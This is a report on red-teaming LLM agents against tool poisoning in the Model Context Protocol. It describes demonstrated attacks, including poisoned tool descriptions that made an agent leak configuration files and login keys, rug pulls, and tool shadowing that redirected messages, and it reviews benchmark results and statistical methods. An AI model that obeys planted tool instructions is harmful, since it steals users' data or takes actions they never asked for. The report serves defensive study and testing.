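# Red teaming LLM agents against tool poisoning: from proof of concept to systematic testing

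## What is tool poisoning, and what does red teaming test?

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, here meaning large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on the results. Tools are programs that look something up or change something. Before calling a tool, the model learns that it exists and how to use it from a short text written by the tool's supplier. In tool poisoning, the supplier puts instructions in that text to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

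Most research on the attack concerns tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services and warns that it has spread faster than its security model has developed. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

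### One request, step by step

Suppose an investor uses an assistant connected to two MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and supplies the text describing them. The investor's broker runs the first server, which has one tool for fetching share prices and another for placing orders. The second server, which converts currencies, comes from a developer the investor has never heard of. The investor asks the assistant to buy ten shares of a company if the price is below a limit.

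The application (the "host") collects information about the available tools before the user's request arrives. According to the official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), it opens a separate connection to each server and requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which lists the parameters it accepts. The schema for the order tool would list a ticker symbol, a number of shares and a limit price, usually with a line of explanation for each. The name, description and schema together make up the tool metadata. The host merges the metadata from all its servers into one registry and, in the simplest arrangement, places all of it in the model's context, the text from which the model works. The context also contains the user's request and the system prompt, which holds the developer's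 standing instructions.

In *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools*, He, Li and colleagues divide what happens next into three steps. First, the model selects a tool, here the one that fetches prices. Second, it fills in the parameters, here the company's ticker symbol. The host passes the call to the broker's server, which runs the tool and returns a price, and the host adds that price to the context. Third, the model interprets the result and concludes that the order can go ahead because the price is below the limit. It then repeats these steps with the order tool and reports back to the investor.

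Some hosts do not load every tool description at the start. The Model Context Protocol's client guidance recommends that applications with many tools hold most definitions back and give the model a search function instead. In its example, this cuts the definitions from about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,000. A poisoned description in such a host has no effect until a search brings it into the context, so a test that loads every description at the start could overstate the host's exposure.

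### Where an attacker's text gets in

A server controls three pieces of text that the model reads. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) explain in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the model uses the tool description while it plans, the parameter descriptions in the input schema while it writes the arguments of a call, and the tool result after the call returns. They found that frameworks, the software libraries that connect a model to its tools, pass along all three without checking them.

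In the investor's case, a poisoned description might lead the model to treat an extra step as required before placing an order. Poisoned schema text might lead it to enter a different number of shares. A poisoned result might contain an instruction along with the price.

The field an attacker poisons only roughly predicts which step the attack affects, because a tool's description stays in the context after the model has finished planning. He et al. write their attacks into tool descriptions and target the two later steps, filling in the tool call and interpreting its result. In one example, a trading agent buys a stock the attacker chose because the description changed how the model filled in the order. In another, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the market data it receives.

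These attacks are possible because tool descriptions are free-form prose. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the protocol doesn't limit their length or content. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Tool descriptions are arguably a harder case than web pages, because an agent has to follow directions in them to use the tools correctly. Honest descriptions also tell the agent when to use a tool and how to format a date, so a filter that removed every instruction from tool metadata would leave the tools unusable.

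### Tool poisoning and its neighbours

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which also carried the first demonstrations, defined the attack as malicious instructions in tool descriptions that the model can see and the user cannot. This report's definition also covers the tool's name and input schema but excludes tool results. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from a non-profit software security group, does count compromised tool outputs as tool poisoning, and Shaikh and Montaruli include some attacks through results in their measurements. Two published figures for tool poisoning may therefore cover different mixtures of attacks.

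Tool metadata and tool results can both carry indirect prompt injection, the wider class of attacks in which instructions reach a model through material it reads rather than from its user. *MCP-ITP* (2026) classes tool poisoning as a specialised form of it. A poisoned result reaches the model only after the agent has called the tool that returns it, whereas poisoned metadata is usually there before the agent has called any tool. This difference matters for testing. For *MCPTox*, a set of test cases for tool poisoning, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took attack texts from older benchmarks built around tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where they succeeded almost 0% of the time. Descriptions that the same researchers wrote for the purpose worked far more often, so a good score on an older injection benchmark is weak evidence that an agent resists tool poisoning.

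Malicious code in the server package is a separate problem from tool poisoning. An MCP server is a program, often running on the user's own computer, and a malicious one can steal files without manipulating a language model. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, likewise separates ordinary programming mistakes in servers, which developers know how to fix, from attacks that work through the model. A poisoned tool's code can be harmless. He et al. create poisoned tools by altering the metadata of legitimate packages that still work, so a reviewer who read only the program logic would find nothing wrong.

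In a rug pull, the server adds poisoned text to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The protocol allows tool lists to change, for good reasons, and a server can notify applications that have subscribed to such changes. But the protocol does not guarantee that the notice will arrive, and applications usually respond to it by fetching the new list, which need not involve the user. According to the NSA guidance, users often remain unaware of changes to a server they have already approved. Checking a description only at installation gives no protection against rug pulls.

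In tool shadowing, one server's description alters how the agent uses a tool that belongs to another server. In the example, the currency converter's description could contain a rule about how to fill in share orders. The agent could then place the wrong order even though the broker's server is honest and its order tool works correctly. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to "see into" one another. This separation holds for messages, since the converter never receives the order, but it does not extend to the model, which reads both servers' descriptions in one context.

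Shadowing leads to a distinction between explicit and implicit poisoning. In explicit poisoning, the user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, such as converting euros to dollars, and that request leads the agent to use the tool. In implicit poisoning, the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description changes how the agent uses other tools. The investor could trigger the rule about share orders without ever converting currency, and the record of tool calls would show only the broker's tools.

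Researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" in slightly different ways. Wang and colleagues apply the terms only to the trigger. In all their cases, including the explicit ones, a legitimate tool performs the harmful action and the poisoned tool never runs. In the attacks that He and colleagues study, the agent does call the poisoned tool, and the harm comes from the parameters it passes or from how it interprets the output. A defence that monitors calls to suspicious tools might catch some of these attacks, but it would miss all of those that Wang and colleagues describe.

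### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states what the attacker controls, knows and wants. The usual one for tool poisoning gives the attacker limited power. In Shaikh and Montaruli's version, the attacker runs one or more servers that the victim has installed, and writes the descriptions, schema text and results those servers send. The attacker cannot touch the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. In the version by He and colleagues, the attacker also does not know which model the agent uses or how its developers built it.

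The attacker then has to get the victim to install the server. Attackers can publish packages in public code repositories, on MCP marketplaces or through links in online forums. He and colleagues looked through the marketplaces by hand and found no sign that these uniformly verify publishers, require signed code or vet submissions. Few barriers remain after installation. The protocol's maintainers wrote in their March 2026 post that most applications treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions. Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only, but a malicious server can use false labels, and the protocol requires applications to distrust a server's labels unless they trust the server for other reasons.

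The remaining safeguard is the user. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Willison suggested treating this recommendation as a requirement. Even then, a confirmation prompt helps only if it shows what the agent is about to send. Invariant Labs found that the prompt in Cursor, a popular coding agent, did not show the full input.

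Shaikh and Montaruli name three objectives an attacker may have: stealing data, causing actions the user never intended, and leaving something behind that survives into later sessions. They mainly measure the first, because stolen data arriving at a server they control is unambiguous evidence. An unintended action, such as an order for the wrong shares, is harder to judge because an observer has to know what the investor asked for.

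### From "it can happen" to a rate

Red teaming means attacking a system to find and measure its weaknesses, with the aim of protecting its owners or the public. For tool poisoning, the system is the whole agent, including the model, the framework around it, the other tools in the session and any approval prompts. The other tools matter because the risk depends on how tools can be combined. The maintainers' post points out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent can also read text from strangers and send data out, an attacker has what they need to steal data.

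Wang and colleagues define a test case, the unit of testing, as an ordinary user request paired with a poisoned tool. It also helps to write down the attacker's goal. One test case for the investor's assistant would combine the request to buy ten shares, a currency converter with a poisoned description, and the goal of getting an order placed for a different company. The tester also needs a success check, which is a rule or program for determining whether the attack worked. In this example, the check could compare the ticker symbol that reached the broker's server with the one in the request.

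Running many test cases gives an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of valid runs. Shaikh and Montaruli set out to test 9,720 combinations. They excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that never took place. In the remaining runs, 2,113 attacks succeeded and 7,102 failed, an ASR of 22.9%. The rate would have been 22.4% if they had counted the errors as failed attacks and 24.9% if they had counted them as successes. The difference is small here, but it grows when errors cluster on one model or framework.

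A proof of concept shows that an attack can work at least once under stated conditions. It does not have to report the number of attempts, so it gives almost no information about how often the attack works. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that fails 98 times in 100 still has a 64% chance of working at least once in fifty tries. A recording of one success shows that the attack is possible, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the attack works almost always or almost never. A failed demonstration is likewise weak evidence that an agent is safe.

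Red teaming in AI began mostly as a search for examples of this kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift from such qualitative findings towards success rates, and argue that people often compare those rates when they should not. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite meaning until the tester has fixed three things:

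- the criterion for success;
- the distribution of attacker goals from which the test cases come;
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed.

In their hypothetical example, one attack method scores 65% and another 40%. This shows that the first method is better only if both scores accurately measure comparable quantities.

Their paper deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it ought to refuse. The argument also applies to tool poisoning, where the distribution has to cover more: the kinds of tool, the requests users make, the places where the text can enter and the harms the attacker might want. One successful run shows that an attack is possible, but measuring how often a range of attacks succeeds on particular systems requires a defined population of attacks, a representative sample, a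 reliable success check and a record of failed runs. If the investor's assistant resisted 95% of a thousand poisoned tool descriptions that tried to steal files, its developers would have a fairly precise figure for file theft through descriptions, but they still wouldn't know how often it could be made to buy the wrong shares.

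## What did the first demonstrations prove, and why did they stay demonstrations?

Invariant Labs named tool poisoning on 1 April 2025 and presented two experiments with the coding agent Cursor as evidence, both using a fake tool for adding two numbers. In the first, the tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read two files before adding the numbers. One was Cursor's configuration file, which often holds passwords for other services, and the other was a key for logging in to remote computers. The agent copied their contents into an extra parameter of the adding tool, which sent them to the attacker's server. In the second experiment, Cursor also had an email tool from a trusted server. The adding tool's description contained a rule about email, and the agent then sent messages to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient.

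Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the notification's two authors, describes the set-up in a personal post as a small server on the researcher's own machine, with one tool whose code was harmless. Neither write-up names the model behind Cursor, gives the number of runs, or mentions a failed attempt. They also differ on which half of the login key the first description requested. In the company's version it was the private half, and in Beurer-Kellner's it was the public half, which is not secret, although the surrounding text refers to private keys.

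*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) described a third attack six days later. Cursor was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted server that offered a random fact of the day. The untrusted server showed the user an innocent tool description to approve, then switched to a poisoned one the second time it started. When the user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The attack combined a rug pull, because the description changed after approval, with implicit poisoning, because the agent never called the fact tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but its dialog showed only a phone number and the start of the text.

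On 9 April Invariant added a variant that needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which is injection through a tool result rather than tool poisoning. This variant produced the only failed attempt that Invariant reported in either post. The text that had worked as a tool description did not work as a message until the researchers adapted it. They suspected that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train them.

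### Three tasks, five models

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) went much further two months later in *Beyond the Protocol*. They followed an attack through three stages: getting a malicious server listed on a marketplace, getting people to install it, and getting an agent to obey it.

For the first stage they submitted a server to three marketplaces. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". This is limited evidence about tool poisoning, because the server's tool description was innocent and a check for poisoned descriptions would have found nothing. The suspicious-looking function in its code also did nothing harmful. The test does show that none of the marketplaces acted on documentation that openly described the server as simulating an attack.

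In the second stage, 20 people, most of them developers, researchers or students, chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock marketplace. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, and 15 participants (75%) chose at least one of them. Participants picked about three servers each, and three random picks would include a malicious server 71% of the time (1 − (9 × 8 × 7)/(13 × 12 × 11)). The similar rates suggest that people did nothing to avoid the malicious servers, though the task may also have steered them towards some servers more than others. After a warning that four servers were malicious, one participant found all four and eight found none.

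The third stage tested five models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool poisoning succeeded in 64% of attempts. "Puppet attacks", which correspond to tool shadowing, succeeded in 52%. Instructions hidden in outside resources that a legitimate tool fetches succeeded in 81%. Results varied widely between models. Tool poisoning worked 97% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% of the time on Llama. Nearly half of the tool poisoning attempts succeeded on GPT-4o, but it refused every puppet attack.

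Song and colleagues reported failed attacks and counted refusals separately. Across the five models, agents refused 8% of the tool poisoning attempts, and another 28% failed without a refusal. For Llama, 77% failed without a refusal. The researchers attributed the low attack success rates against Llama mainly to poor tool use rather than recognition of the attack, so its 10% attack success rate is not a sign of caution.

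The paper gives 30 attempts per model for each type of attack in one place and 10 repetitions in another. The team's code repository, *MCP-Artifact*, gives 20 for each combination of task, attack and model. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits three tasks run ten times each. If that is right, there were 450 runs, 150 of them for tool poisoning. The repository also lists five client applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, but the published results are broken down only by model, so they don't show whether the client made a difference.

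Later, He and colleagues wrote that Song's team had provided only three examples of malicious packages, all about weather reporting. That is roughly right for the released attack code, whose three tasks all begin with a user asking about the weather. In one the agent reads a private file, in another it reports the wrong weather, and in the third it tries to transfer a small sum of cryptocurrency. The team built each task for all three types of attack, for a total of nine implementations. The example printed in the paper is instead a tool that understates a cryptocurrency's price by 10%. He and colleagues are right that the range of cases was narrow, but they leave out the repeated runs, the comparison of models and the user study, which make Song's work a small experiment rather than just a proof of concept.

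### A pilot with a different goal

Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) published a position paper the same month, *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, and supported it with what they called pilot experiments. They used simulated agents instead of commercial products. The agents ran on eight models from OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance and had 20 tasks, drawn from a mock online shop and a crafting game. The researchers wrote the attack in six ways and placed each version either in a tool's description or in its response, which gives 240 trials.

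Most of the attack methods came from jailbreaking research, as did the goal of making the agent produce harmful material such as code for breaking into computers. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the agent's text as harmful. Making an agent quietly buy the wrong item would not have counted, although the researchers separately recorded how much worse the agents performed their ordinary tasks.

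Their main conclusion was that every agent was vulnerable to at least one attack method, but in 11 of the 48 combinations of model and method, attacks through descriptions never succeeded. OpenAI's o3-mini resisted five of the six methods completely when the attack text was in a description, but attacks succeeded 20% to 70% of the time when it was in a response. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable to attacks through responses. Invariant had suspected the opposite from its WhatsApp experiment, though the goals were so different that neither result settles the question.

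Some of the figures are inconsistent. The highest success rate in the main results is 77%, for Qwen3-14B, and is supposedly an average over descriptions and responses. But the separate figures for the same model and method are 0% and 56%, which average 28%.

Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against GPT-4o 47% of the time in Song's experiment and between 7% and 17% of the time in Fang's. The difference doesn't show that Song's team had better attacks, because one team counted stolen files and altered answers while the other counted harmful text. Chouldechova and colleagues call such comparisons apples-to-oranges.

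### What a single success is good for

Invariant pointed out that MCP's security model assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy. One login key leaked through a tool for adding numbers is enough to refute that assumption, whatever the attack's success rate. Developers also don't need to know that rate to see that an approval dialog should show everything the agent is about to send. An attack that works one time in twenty can still matter, because it would hit about fifty of a thousand users who each triggered it once.

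The April posts were meant to warn people quickly. Invariant wrote that it wanted to raise awareness, and it urged users to be careful with third-party servers. On 6 April, Invariant Labs released *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* (2025), three short scripts that anyone could use to repeat the attacks. By 9 April, Willison had shared both sets of demonstrations with a wide readership of software developers.

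Two days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a free, open-source scanner that reads a user's MCP configuration, connects to each server and fetches its tool descriptions. It looks for hidden instructions, partly with checks on the user's machine and partly by sending tool names and descriptions to Invariant's own models. It also flags descriptions that refer to another server's tools, as in shadowing. To detect rug pulls, it stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description and reports any change. The announcement shows one example scan and gives no detection rate, so it offers the same kind of evidence for the defence as there was for the attack. Invariant's posts also advertised its paid security products, and this commercial interest is a reason to check its broader claims, but anyone could test the attacks by running the scripts.

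Invariant's broader claims went beyond its experiments. It said that Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier were susceptible, and that the attack would work on any client that did not properly check or display tool descriptions. The notification contains no experiment on any of these companies' products. The argument was reasonable, because all such clients give the model text that the user does not see. But the model also has to obey that text, and it may not. GPT-4o refused all 30 of Song's puppet attacks.

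Later in April 2025, two posts from another security company, Trail of Bits, added new attack mechanisms. *Jumping the line* (2025) explained how a poisoned description can take effect before the user has called any tool on the malicious server. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), published two days later, described a tool that forwards the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase.

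At least one of the warnings proved accurate. *Deadbugz currently active MCP supply chain campaign* (Fogel, August 2026) reported that attackers were distributing a server that behaves normally for three tool calls, then changes its metadata to make agents look for login keys and cloud passwords. Invariant had demonstrated nearly the same attack 16 months earlier, except that its server made the change the second time it started rather than after three calls.

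Invariant's demonstration gave later testers an attack to rerun, but developers were slow to add checks. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven client applications for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, using four attacks, the first of which closely copied Invariant's adding tool. Seven months after the demonstration, five of the seven clients still did not check the descriptions that servers sent them.

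### What three successes cannot show

Suppose we treat Invariant's three attacks through tool descriptions as three independent trials of one kind of attack with a fixed probability of success, *p*. This is generous, since they were different attacks. All three succeeded, which happens with probability *p*³. The standard exact 95% interval has its lower end where that probability falls to 2.5%:

*p*³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.29

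The upper end of the range is 100%, so three successes out of three could come from an attack that always works or from one that fails seven times in ten.

Even this interval holds only if there were no other attempts. If the three successes had come from 30 attempts, the interval would run from about 2% to 27%, entirely below the first one, and readers of the blog posts would have seen the same screenshots. Invariant published no count of its attempts. Nothing suggests that it had 27 failures, but the WhatsApp post mentions at least one text that had to be rewritten.

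Someone who rewrites an attack after each failure is testing a different attack each time, so the final text may work nearly every time even if nine drafts failed. There are therefore two probabilities to estimate: how often the finished attack works when someone runs it again, and how often an attacker's first draft works. Invariant could have estimated the first with little extra work, since twenty successes in twenty further runs would have raised the lower limit from 29% to 83%. Estimating the second requires a log of the drafts.

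The failures are uncertain too. None of the 30 puppet attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, but by the same method, the true success rate on those three tasks could be as high as about 12%.

For Song's figures, the shortage was of tasks. Let *m* be the number of tasks and *n* the number of times each is run. If the true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of *τ*, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across tasks, the standard error of the overall rate is

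√(*τ*²/*m* + *w*/(*mn*))

More repetitions shrink only the second term. If a model's average success rate is 64% and *τ* is 30 percentage points, three tasks run ten times each give a standard error of about 19 points. Running each of those tasks a thousand times would reduce it only to about 17. Thirty different tasks run once each would also take 30 runs, but would reduce it to about 9. The value of *τ* is a guess, but any sizeable variation between tasks is a reason to add tasks before adding repetitions.

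The researchers also chose the tasks by hand, presumably because they seemed likely to work or easy to explain. The formula treats them as a random sample from a larger population, and no interval corrects for this selection.

### Why the testing stopped there

He et al. give the most direct explanation for why the first attacks stayed demonstrations, which is that someone had to write each poisoned tool by hand. They considered it impractical to do this for every kind of tool an agent might use, so they automated the writing.

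A tester cannot simply reuse one attack everywhere, because the plausible harms depend on the tool. An attacker might change an order through a trading tool, or the recipient of a message through a social media tool. Before writing the tool description, the tester has to work out what the tool does, what people ask of it and what an attacker would gain. Invariant's attack, which stole a login key, avoided this work because almost any tool can carry it, but it left the more specific harms untested.

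Their third obstacle is that a poisoned package must still run. This matters when imitating a supply-chain attack, in which a victim installs real software, but it seems less convincing as a reason why the earlier work stayed small. Invariant's addition tool took a few lines of code, and in implicit poisoning the poisoned tool never runs. A tester could therefore study many attacks by giving the model a tool description with no working program behind it.

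Two further reasons are inferences from how the work was done. The first is that commercial clients are hard to test in bulk. Their developers can change the model, the hidden instructions or the approval dialog at any time, and outsiders often cannot see which model is answering. Huang and colleagues gave a version number for every client they tested, but could list Cursor's model only as "multiple models with default setting". Many clients also expect a person to click through approvals. A few recordings take an afternoon, but a thousand runs would take weeks, and the product might change before they finished.

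The second reason is that a single vivid case is effective in a security disclosure. A company that receives a report of a flaw needs steps to reproduce it, and readers remember a stolen chat history better than a table of percentages. Waiting to collect a sample would also have delayed the warning while people went on installing servers. This reason explains Invariant's posts better than it explains the two academic papers, which included repeated trials.

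In mid-2025, the academic teams also lacked a good set of safety tests built around MCP services and had little data for making one, according to Fang and colleagues. Earlier tool-safety research had mostly assumed that tools had already been vetted. Each team therefore invented its own tasks, goals and success checks, and could not combine its results with anyone else's. Fang and colleagues suggested converting the tools from older safety tests into MCP servers as a quick start. That would have supplied tools and user requests, but probably not effective attacks, since Wang and colleagues found that older attack texts rarely work in tool descriptions. MCPTox was an attempt to supply new attacks in large numbers.

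## What did the first large test sets measure?

Benchmarks for testing agents under attack existed before MCP. Two widely used ones, InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) and AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), place the attacker's instructions in tool results. In InjecAgent, for example, an agent fetches a product review that contains a command. Neither benchmark tests commands placed in a tool's description.

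The old attacks almost never worked when moved into tool descriptions, so reusing them, though the easiest option, would not have filled the gap. Wang and colleagues tested InjecAgent's attacks this way on Qwen3-8b, a small Alibaba model that can run with or without a reasoning phase. With reasoning on, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% for the cases they had written for MCPTox. With reasoning off, the figures were 0.0% and 14.0%.

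They hypothesize that the attacks were less prominent in tool descriptions. A tool result is the newest text in the model's context when it arrives, so a command inside it stands out, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. The InjecAgent texts also contained a command but no condition for when it applied, so the model had no occasion to act on it.

The experiment changed the position of the text and compared it with attacks that did have such a condition, so it cannot show whether the position or the missing condition explains the result. Adding conditions to the InjecAgent texts, or moving the MCPTox texts into tool results, would have helped. Invariant Labs had the reverse problem when it moved its WhatsApp attack from a description to a message. Together, the two results suggest that an attack has to fit its location, not that one location is safer. Both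 are thin evidence, since the transfer test covered a single model.

### How MCPTox builds and scores a case

Wang and colleagues released MCPTox in August 2025, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it in March 2026. They started from 45 real MCP servers in eight application areas, with 353 tools between them. They then built and ran each case in four steps:

1. They chose a tool, and a language model wrote an ordinary user request that would call for it.
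2. The language model received an attack pattern, an example and the full list of the server's tools, and wrote a poisoned tool. The harmful action had to be one that a legitimate tool on the same server could carry out.
3. A person checked that the action was possible and that the parameters it mentioned existed.
4. The researchers put the poisoned description in the system prompt beside the legitimate ones, gave the model the request, and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments.

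There are three attack patterns:

- **Explicit function hijacking** (224 cases). A request for something the poisoned tool offers, such as the current time, leads the model to call a more powerful tool and do harm.
- **Implicit function hijacking** (548 cases). A request for something else, such as creating a file, sets off the same kind of harmful call.
- **Implicit parameter tampering** (725 cases). The model calls the tool the user wanted, but with a value the attacker chose, as in the investor's order for the wrong shares.

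These counts add up to 1,497, but Wang and colleagues' abstract in the AAAI proceedings gives 1,348, and an earlier version gave 1,312. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports 10 risk categories in one place and 11 in another. These discrepancies don't change the broad results, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which cases the published rates include.

Each run gets one of four labels. "Success" means the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action. "Ignored" means it followed the user's request as if the poisoned text were absent. "Direct execution" means it was misled by the description but called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers count as a failed attack because it is less stealthy. "Refused" means it identified the text as suspicious and declined. The attack success rate excludes garbled outputs, so for a model that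 often produces them, it covers only the remaining runs.

MCPTox uses real servers, but its score depends only on the tool call the model writes. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, lists MCPTox as scored on tool calls and two of its successors as scored on execution. A success in MCPTox shows that the model tried to send an email to the attacker, but not whether the email would have gone out.

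### What it found in 2025 models

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%. All of these models were available by 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old by then, so the rates are a historical baseline and a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

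Parameter tampering succeeded most often, at 46.7%, followed by explicit hijacking at 36.7% and implicit hijacking at 26.7%. However, the paper's detailed results average only about 31% for explicit hijacking, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of hijacking but leaves the order unchanged. The researchers suggest that tampering is harder for a model to detect because the call matches the request and only one value is wrong.

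They also tried adding stock emphatic phrases to the poisoned descriptions. Two versions raised the average success rate across 20 settings by 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, but one of them cut the success rate of parameter tampering on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%.

Reasoning made a much larger difference:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
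| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

The average increase is 29.5 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 27.8%, which is the gap for the smallest model.) This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because each model's weights stayed the same and only the mode changed, but it covers only one family of models.

Refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of valid runs. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text, and 18.9% were labelled direct execution, which other testers might well count as a success. Wang and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to safety training that focuses on harmful content. Reading a file or sending an email with a trusted tool is not harmful content, so it does not trigger a refusal.

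MCPTox did fix the shortage of tasks that limited Song's experiment. If 1,348 cases were independent, a success rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. They are not fully independent, because cases on the same server share its tools. If each server has *b* cases and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

With 30 cases per server and a guessed *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 3.9 and the standard error is about 2.6 points, still far below the roughly 19 points that three tasks might give. But this standard error reflects precision only within the three patterns, and a large number of cases can make a test set look more varied than it is. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, an extreme example, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited 10,200 runs from their own earlier experiments and found only 15 distinct situations behind them.

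### Running the tools for real

Later test sets ran the agent's calls and measured their effects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, took 304 working tools from 25 servers, choosing the most popular ones on a public marketplace. They altered these tools by fixed rules to make 405 attack tools, which they combined with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals to get 2,000 cases. After each run they checked the state of the machine, for instance whether a phone number in a file had changed or a process had stopped.

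Their 12 attack types cover the three stages of using a tool: planning, filling in the call, and handling the result. Across ten models, the average success rate was 40.35%. The 75.83% peak given in the introduction matches no model's average in the results, where the highest is 60.94%, for DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded only 20.21% of the time. The most successful attack, at 76.5%, was also one of the least harmful in the set. It added a parameter to the input schema requesting the language model's name.

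Results for individual models show the benefit of testing several stages. Instructions in tool descriptions worked on GPT-5 in 48.9% of cases, but instructions in a tool result that posed as the user worked in only 0.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 2.6% and 91.8%. Which model appears much safer therefore depends on which of the two stages is tested.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent still did its job, since an agent that does nothing is safe but useless. They define

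net resilient performance = share of user tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 scored highest, at 53%, completing 84% of tasks while attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time. The formula multiplies the average completion rate by the average share of attacks that failed, as though the two were independent. If an agent completes half its tasks and half the attacks on it succeed, it scores 25% whether all of its completed tasks were compromised or none were, even though the first agent never completes a task safely and the second does so half the time.

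*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen et al., 2025) avoids this problem by judging the user's task and the attack separately in every run. One of its cases closely resembles the investor's order. The user asks about one company's shares, and a poisoned tool description substitutes another company's ticker symbol. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong symbol. Kimi K2 noticed the danger and refused to call any tool, while Grok-4 noticed it and finished the task with the right symbol, a difference that the attack success rate alone would not show.

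The test set contains 245 cases, each pairing a task from an existing suite, MCP-Universe, with one attack. The agent had up to 20 rounds of reasoning and tool use, which these papers call "multi-turn" even though the user sends only one request. The tasks are hard, and the 13 models completed between 16% and 46% of them with no attack present and between 9% and 21% under attack. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the agent failed at the task before it reached the step the attacker needed.

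Overall attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini, but they combine very different attacks. About a quarter of the cases give the attacker control of the host application or the user's message, which is outside the usual threat model for tool poisoning. Attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time, which raised the overall rates. Within tool poisoning, descriptions that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other five kinds averaged 19.05%. Those five included changing parameters, which had been the most successful tactic in MCPTox but worked only about 19% of the time here.

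The 245 cases are split among 20 attack types, so some types have very few. Redirection appears to have 11 cases, judging by its percentages. The type that embeds shell commands in descriptions has 31, enough to show a real difference between models. The attack worked in 84% of cases on o4-mini and 3% on Claude 4 Sonnet. In a side experiment with 53 cases, going from two servers to four raised the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 43.4% to 47.2%. Zong and colleagues interpret this as a greater risk from more servers, but the increase is only two extra successes.

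They also ran a control that the other sets lack. They gave harmless tools alarming descriptions, full of warnings about danger and sensitive data, and checked whether four models would stop using them. None of them stopped, though GPT-5 and Grok-4 responded by making the new code repository private. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B took no precautions. The researchers count this as an absence of false alarms, but the result would be the same if the models paid little attention to warnings in general.

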